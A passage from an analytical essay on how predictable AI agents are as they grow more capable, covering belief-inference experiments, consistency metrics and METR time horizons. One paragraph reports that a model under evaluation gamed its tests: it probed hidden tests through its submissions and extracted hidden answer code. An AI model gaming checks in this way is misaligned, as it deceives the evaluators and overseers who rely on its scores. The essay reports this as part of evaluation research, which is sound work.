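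In the simplest case, a predictor as strong as the agent can predict it perfectly. For example, a second copy of a deterministic chess program can predict every move the first will make, given the same position and computing time. In the definition from *Predictable Artificial Intelligence*, using a stronger predictor amounts to increasing the budget b, which can lower the unpredictability Q but can't raise it.

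A predictor as capable as the agent can remove the uncertainty that comes from a lack of skill, but for most agents that isn't enough to predict what they will do. Two equally good programmers may fix a bug in different ways, so the predictor also has to know the agent's habits. Even an exact copy of the agent will often take a different route, because sampling and rounding make repeated runs diverge. A copy also has to do the task to forecast it, which takes as much compute as the original run and may have the same side effects unless someone simulates the tools.

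Stronger predictors help in practice. In Hong and Roth's experiment, for example, the stronger model judge made better forecasts than the weaker one even without explanations. But no published experiment appears to vary the skill of agents and predictors together and score forecasts of the next action, which a test of the argument would need. People can't improve as fast as models do, so the argument still applies to unaided human observers.

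### When the observer has the wrong goal in mind

The chess forecast also depends on knowing the goal, which the rules of chess supply. An observer who gets the goal slightly wrong can misread a player's moves. According to commentary from the Future of Life Institute, this happened with AlphaGo, the program that beat top professionals at the board game Go. The professionals expected a strong opponent to build a visible lead in territory early, but AlphaGo's goal was to win by any margin, so they took some of its moves for mistakes.

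According to the commentary, anyone who thinks X is the best move and sees AlphaGo play Y should conclude that they misjudged one of the two. That is sound advice when the program plays better than any human. But a surprising action from a language-model agent that fails a third of its tasks may well be a blunder, and an observer can't tell from the surprise alone whether the agent found a better action than they did or made a mistake.

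The goals of language-model agents are also less certain than those of a chess player. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, tried to measure the abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. The model exploited bugs in the tests or used disallowed strategies at a higher detected rate than any public model METR had tested in the same scaffold. In one task, it put code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

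An observer who expected the agent to do the work as intended would have been wrong about how it got its score. Assuming instead that it would seek a high score by any means would have led the observer to expect some kind of cheating, though not these particular exploits. METR adds that the scaffold's prompts may also affect how often a model cheats, so even the apparent goal may not be a fixed property of the model.

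### One belief behind many answers

The argument from coherence runs the other way:

1. An agent that does well on many tasks has to use what it knows consistently. If it treats a patient as probably ill when deciding on a test and as probably healthy when deciding on a bet, at least one of these decisions will tend to be poor.
2. The choices of more capable agents therefore fit a single set of beliefs and goals more closely.
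3. An observer can infer these beliefs and goals from a limited sample of choices.
4. The observer can then predict the agent's choices in situations that nobody has tested.

The best evidence for this is Smolin and Wilder's *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026). They tested whether a single number, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief, is enough to predict its answers to many different questions about the same case.

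They used 500 cases in each of three domains. In one, the model read a patient's profile and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In another, it read the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out which of them is secretly a werewolf, and judged one of the players. In the third, it read the design of a social-science experiment and judged which of two conditions would produce the higher average result. Nine models answered 16 questions about every case, reasoning before each answer. The table shows the questions for kidney disease.

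| Question | Versions |
|---|---|
| How probable is the disease, as a number? | 1 |
| Which of five ranges contains the probability? | 1 |
| How likely is the disease, from "very unlikely" to "very likely"? | 1 |
| Should this patient be screened? (no rule given) | 1 |
| The same, if screening is right above a probability of 5%, 10%, 20% or 33.3% | 4 |
| Would you accept a bet that wins 19, 9, 4 or 2 points if the patient is ill and loses 1 point if not? | 4 |
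| Should this patient be screened, if missing a case is 19, 9, 4 or 2 times as bad as screening a healthy patient? | 4 |

A model that maximises its expected payoff should give the same answer to the last three kinds of question. A bet that wins 4 points or loses 1 breaks even at a probability of 20%, and so does screening when a missed case is four times as bad as a needless test.

A single number could encode any behaviour if the rule that connects it to the answers were complicated enough. Smolin and Wilder therefore allow only a simple rule. If z is the belief, between 0 and 1, then the model's chance of answering yes to a decision question satisfies

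logit P(yes) = α + β × logit(z)

where logit(x) is ln(x / (1 − x)) and β is positive, so a stronger belief always makes a yes more likely. The model's numerical probability, when it gives one, varies around z itself.

They estimated α and β for each question from about four fifths of the cases, including a small set used to decide when to stop fitting. For each remaining case, they inferred z from some of the answers and predicted the others. In the main test, they predicted the thirteen decisions from the answers to the three probability questions, and vice versa.

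For highly capable models, the predictions had a concordance of 0.8 to 0.95 and accounted for 60–90% of the variation in the answers. Concordance extends AUROC to answers with more than two values, and 0.5 is again chance. Scores were much lower for less capable models and broadly rose with an index of general capability. More elaborate versions, with two hidden numbers for each case or a more flexible curve, predicted no better.

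### New framings and new domains

An observer who needed examples of every kind of question would have little use for the belief. Smolin and Wilder therefore also predicted answers to kinds of decision that were missing from the data used for fitting. For these tests, all the decision questions share one formula, in which τ is the threshold the question implies:

logit P(yes) = α + β × (logit(z) − logit(τ))

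Suppose α is 0, the model believes a patient has a 30% chance of being ill, and the threshold for saying yes is 20%. With β = 1, the model says yes 63% of the time. With β = 10, it says yes more than 99% of the time. Capable models came closer to switching sharply from no to yes at the threshold, while weaker models' decisions followed their beliefs only loosely.

The researchers fitted the formula to two of the three framings (thresholds, bets and error costs) and tested it on the third. They did the same with the three domains, and then combined both tests. For the most capable models, the AUROC stayed close to 1 in all these tests, and the predictions accounted for roughly 60–80% of the variation. For weaker models, predictions were much less accurate when the formula had not been fitted to examples of the same kind.

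The wording of the question explains part of this difference. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision that was worded differently. These effects were largely absent in the strongest models. Forecasting a strong model therefore mostly requires knowing the stakes, but forecasting a weak one also requires knowing how the user will phrase the question.

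Asking a capable model for a probability was an efficient way to learn its belief. For the best models, this one answer provided over 90% of the above-chance predictive power of all the other answers together. The models were poor at forecasting their own conduct, so a developer may learn more about what a model will do with a patient by asking it about the patient than by asking it to predict its own decision.

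However, the belief depends partly on the model's reasoning in a given run. Smolin and Wilder had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason five times about each of 30 cases per domain, and then sampled five probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the probabilities for the same case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. An observer who had seen answers from one line of reasoning could still predict the answers that followed another, but often less well. So a forecaster who has watched other runs of a task knows what the model usually believes, but perhaps not what it believes in the current run.

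### From a belief to an action

These results support the argument from coherence for a narrow set of decisions. The unknown always has two possible values, and the model makes one decision at a time. Twelve of the thirteen decision questions also state when to say yes, so the experiment tests whether an observer can infer a model's beliefs but hardly tests whether they can infer its goals. Goals are harder to infer than beliefs for an agent that may prioritize a high score over finishing the task.

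Once an observer knows the belief, they only have to compare it with a threshold to predict the choice. In chess, knowing that Kasparov wants to win and thinks his position is good doesn't reveal his next move, because finding the move takes his skill. The two arguments are compatible. Greater capability can make choices easier to predict when they follow simply from what an agent believes, and harder when they take skill the observer lacks. An agent's run usually contains both kinds of choice. Whether a coding agent asks before it deletes a file may depend on how likely it thinks the user is to object, while its fix for an obscure bug may be one that nobody predicted.

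Smolin and Wilder also don't report how well one model's inferred belief predicts another model's decisions, a control that matters elsewhere in research on prediction. If all capable models agree on which patients are at risk, the inferred belief may contain a lot of information about the patient and little about the model. This is a real possibility, because Blandfort and Pawar found that other models' measured conduct was the best predictor of a model's own.

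The other missing control is a noise ceiling. In the main experiment, each model answered each question once per case, at a temperature of 1. A weak model's answers might be hard to predict because its beliefs conflict from question to question, or because it would answer the same question differently next time. Only the first is the kind of incoherence the argument depends on. The trend with capability also rests on nine models, and for one of them, Llama 3.1 70B, the researchers kept only 63% of the Werewolf cases because they dropped any case with an unreadable answer.

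Results on the argument's other steps are mixed. Hägele and colleagues found no consistent relationship between a model's size and how incoherent its errors are, and Bellot and colleagues proved that an agent's behaviour in one environment may fit several beliefs that lead to different choices elsewhere. The successful transfer between domains suggests that this problem didn't arise for simple decisions. However, none of the tests changed how the model's own actions affect the world, which is what changes in Bellot and colleagues' medical example.

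### Errors where people don't expect them

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) warned earlier that capable models could be harder to predict. It compared weaker and stronger models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on tasks such as addition, anagrams and science questions, and related their errors to how difficult people find each question.

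Questions that were easy for people were generally easier for the models too. But as models grew and received more training to follow instructions, there was still no level of difficulty at which users could rely on them completely. Much of the improvement was on hard questions, and some errors on easy ones remained. Early models often avoided questions they couldn't answer, whereas later ones more often gave plausible wrong answers, and people who checked the answers frequently missed the errors. The stronger models were less sensitive to changes in the wording of a question, though not at every level of difficulty.

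The stronger models were more accurate overall, but the title calls them less reliable because people couldn't use a task's difficulty to decide when to trust them. Rabanser and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that a highly capable system can be unreliable, and they describe their four dimensions of reliability as independent of raw capability. The paper's finding concerns single answers from models up to GPT-4, so it's better evidence of what can go wrong than of how current agents behave.

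### Changes that follow from the success rate alone

Outcome consistency depends on capability, although independence from capability is a reasonable aim for a measure of reliability. The score is (2p − 1)², where p is the success rate. It falls from 0.64 to 0 as the success rate rises from 10% to 50%, then returns to 0.64 at 90%. A researcher comparing agents with success rates between 10% and 50% would conclude that capability makes agents more erratic, while one comparing agents between 50% and 90% would conclude that it makes them more consistent.

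Averaging over many tasks doesn't remove this effect. If q is the average success rate and σ_b² is the variance of success rates between tasks, then

average outcome consistency = (2q − 1)² + 4σ_b²

The first term depends only on accuracy, while the second is larger when the agent reliably solves some tasks and reliably fails others. Dividing the second term by its maximum, 4q(1 − q), gives the intraclass correlation (ICC), so for pass/fail tasks the ICC measures how much more consistent an agent is than its accuracy alone would make it.

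This explains why GPT-4o had higher outcome consistency than GPT-5 but a lower ICC on the hardest GAIA questions in Mustahsan and colleagues' experiment. Accuracy alone accounts for 0.75 of GPT-4o's outcome consistency of 0.83, but for only 0.01 of GPT-5's 0.63. The rest of GPT-5's consistency comes from differences between questions, which a forecaster could learn.

Figures from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) show the same effect in real work. Between March and October 2026, the estimated success rate of the company's coding agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. This made the agents harder to forecast, because in March they had usually failed. If a forecaster knew only a task's length and predicted the average success rate for that length, their expected Brier score worsened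 from 0.18 to 0.25 on the shorter tasks and from 0.11 to 0.23 on the longer ones.

A forecaster who knows the type of task can recover some of this loss. In the same data, the agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models and serve them to users. These are OpenAI's own estimates for its own staff's tasks, so the rates may not apply elsewhere.

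### Longer tasks

More capable agents also get longer tasks, which makes comparisons over time harder. Suppose a run succeeds only if every step does, and each step succeeds independently with probability s. A run of n steps then succeeds with probability sⁿ. If s is 99%, a 10-step run succeeds about 90% of the time, but a 100-step run succeeds only about 37% of the time.

| Steps | Success at 99% per step | Outcome consistency | Success at 99.9% per step | Outcome consistency |
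|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 0.65 | 99% | 0.96 |
| 100 | 37% | 0.07 | 90% | 0.66 |
| 300 | 5% | 0.81 | 74% | 0.23 |
| 1,000 | 0% | 1.00 | 37% | 0.07 |

The agent with 99% reliability per step is hardest to predict on tasks of about 69 steps, where it is equally likely to succeed or fail. If each step is ten times less likely to fail, the hardest length to predict is about 693 steps. The better agent is much more predictable on any task of up to 100 steps, but if a company then gives it tasks ten times as long, its results will be as uncertain as before. Consistency on long tasks is not enough to determine how reliable either agent's individual steps are.

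The steps in real tasks aren't independent. Agents repair some of their mistakes, which raises success on long tasks, while other mistakes lead to further ones. The formula still shows why a better agent can look less steady on a benchmark with longer tasks than its predecessor did on shorter ones.

### The band of uncertain tasks

Time horizons can be used to find the tasks on which a real agent's success is uncertain. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the organisation measures them. METR estimates how long human experts need for each of more than a hundred software tasks, usually runs an agent six times on each task, and fits a curve relating the agent's success to the human time. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it predicts an 80% chance. The agent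 will probably complete a task whose length falls between the two, but it can't be relied on to do so.

A forum post in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's original figures for o3 and GPT-5. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 are METR's first estimates, from February 2026.

| Model | 80% horizon | 50% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 20 minutes | 1 hour 32 minutes | 4.6 |
| GPT-5 | 25 minutes | 2 hours 17 minutes | 5.5 |
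| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 hour 3 minutes | 14 hours 30 minutes | 13.8 |

Both horizons rose, so success is a safe forecast on more tasks. But the uncertain band also widened and moved to longer tasks. In March, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake, which lowered Opus 4.6's 50% horizon to about 12 hours. Even with that correction, the band would cover tasks from about one hour to 12 hours.

If steps were independent and equally reliable, and their number grew in proportion to the time a person needs, the ratio would be only 3.1. The measured ratios are larger, probably because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. METR's breakdown supports this. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

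Most of the apparent uncertainty is therefore about which task the agent has received. A forecaster who knows only that a task takes about two hours would give GPT-5 even odds of success and expect a Brier score of 0.25. A forecaster who also knew which third the task belonged to, and gave even odds only on the mixed tasks, would score about 0.08. That score is somewhat optimistic, because an agent with a 90% chance of success on a task will pass all six runs 53% of the time and so appear never to fail.

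METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, which would matter more for agents that act without supervision. Measuring it would require many more tasks, and very short ones, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. METR expects the trend at high reliability to resemble the trends at 50% and 80%, but this is an extrapolation.

Recent figures are even less certain. In May 2026, METR estimated a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that its tasks don't allow reliable measurements beyond that length. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) described this difficulty as growing. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating. Estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR re-estimated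 14 models on a larger set of tasks in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), GPT-5's 50% horizon rose from 137 to 214 minutes.

Horizons on real work may be much shorter than on benchmarks. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong. He points out that the 80% horizon in OpenAI's internal data grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from METR's chart predicted. METR also describes its tasks as cleaner than most real work. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 46% of tasks of two to four hours, a length that the best models in METR's tests usually manage. The comparison is loose because the agents, tasks and standards of success all differ, but it's a good reason not to read a benchmark horizon as the length of task a manager can safely hand over.

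### Direction by measure

Some measures improve with capability, others show no clear trend, and at least one gets worse. The confounds in the last column could create an apparent trend when predictability hasn't changed, or hide a real one.

| Measure | Direction with capability | Evidence | Main confound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of task completed 80% of the time | Rises | METR, on software tasks | Cheating, and tasks cleaner than real work |
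| Outcome consistency | No clear trend | Rabanser and colleagues, 15 models | Falls and then rises with the success rate |
| ICC | Rises from GPT-4o to GPT-5 | Mustahsan and colleagues, on GAIA | Depends on the mix of easy and hard tasks |
| Trajectory consistency | Unclear | Mehta and Yagubyan, few models each | Number of valid routes to the same result |
| Error-incoherence | Mixed | Hägele and colleagues | Equals the pass rate on a single pass/fail task |
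| Overconfidence about success | Mostly falls | Suvarna and colleagues; Rabanser and colleagues | Shrinks when success rises and forecasts stay high |
| Ranking of own successes above failures | No consistent trend | Rabanser and colleagues; Barkan and colleagues | Differences in task difficulty |
| Forecasts of own conduct | No detectable difference | Blandfort and Pawar | Only three frontier models |
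| Decisions predicted from an inferred belief | Become easier to predict | Smolin and Wilder, nine models | Random variation in weaker models' answers |
| Recognition of a failing run by a monitor | Becomes harder | Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues, 17 models | About 59 pairs of runs per model |
| People's use of difficulty to foresee errors | No safe level of difficulty appears | Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, models up to GPT-4 | Single answers from old models |
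| Next action, forecast by a less skilled observer | Harder in theory | The chess argument, with no direct test on agents | Surprising actions may be mistakes |
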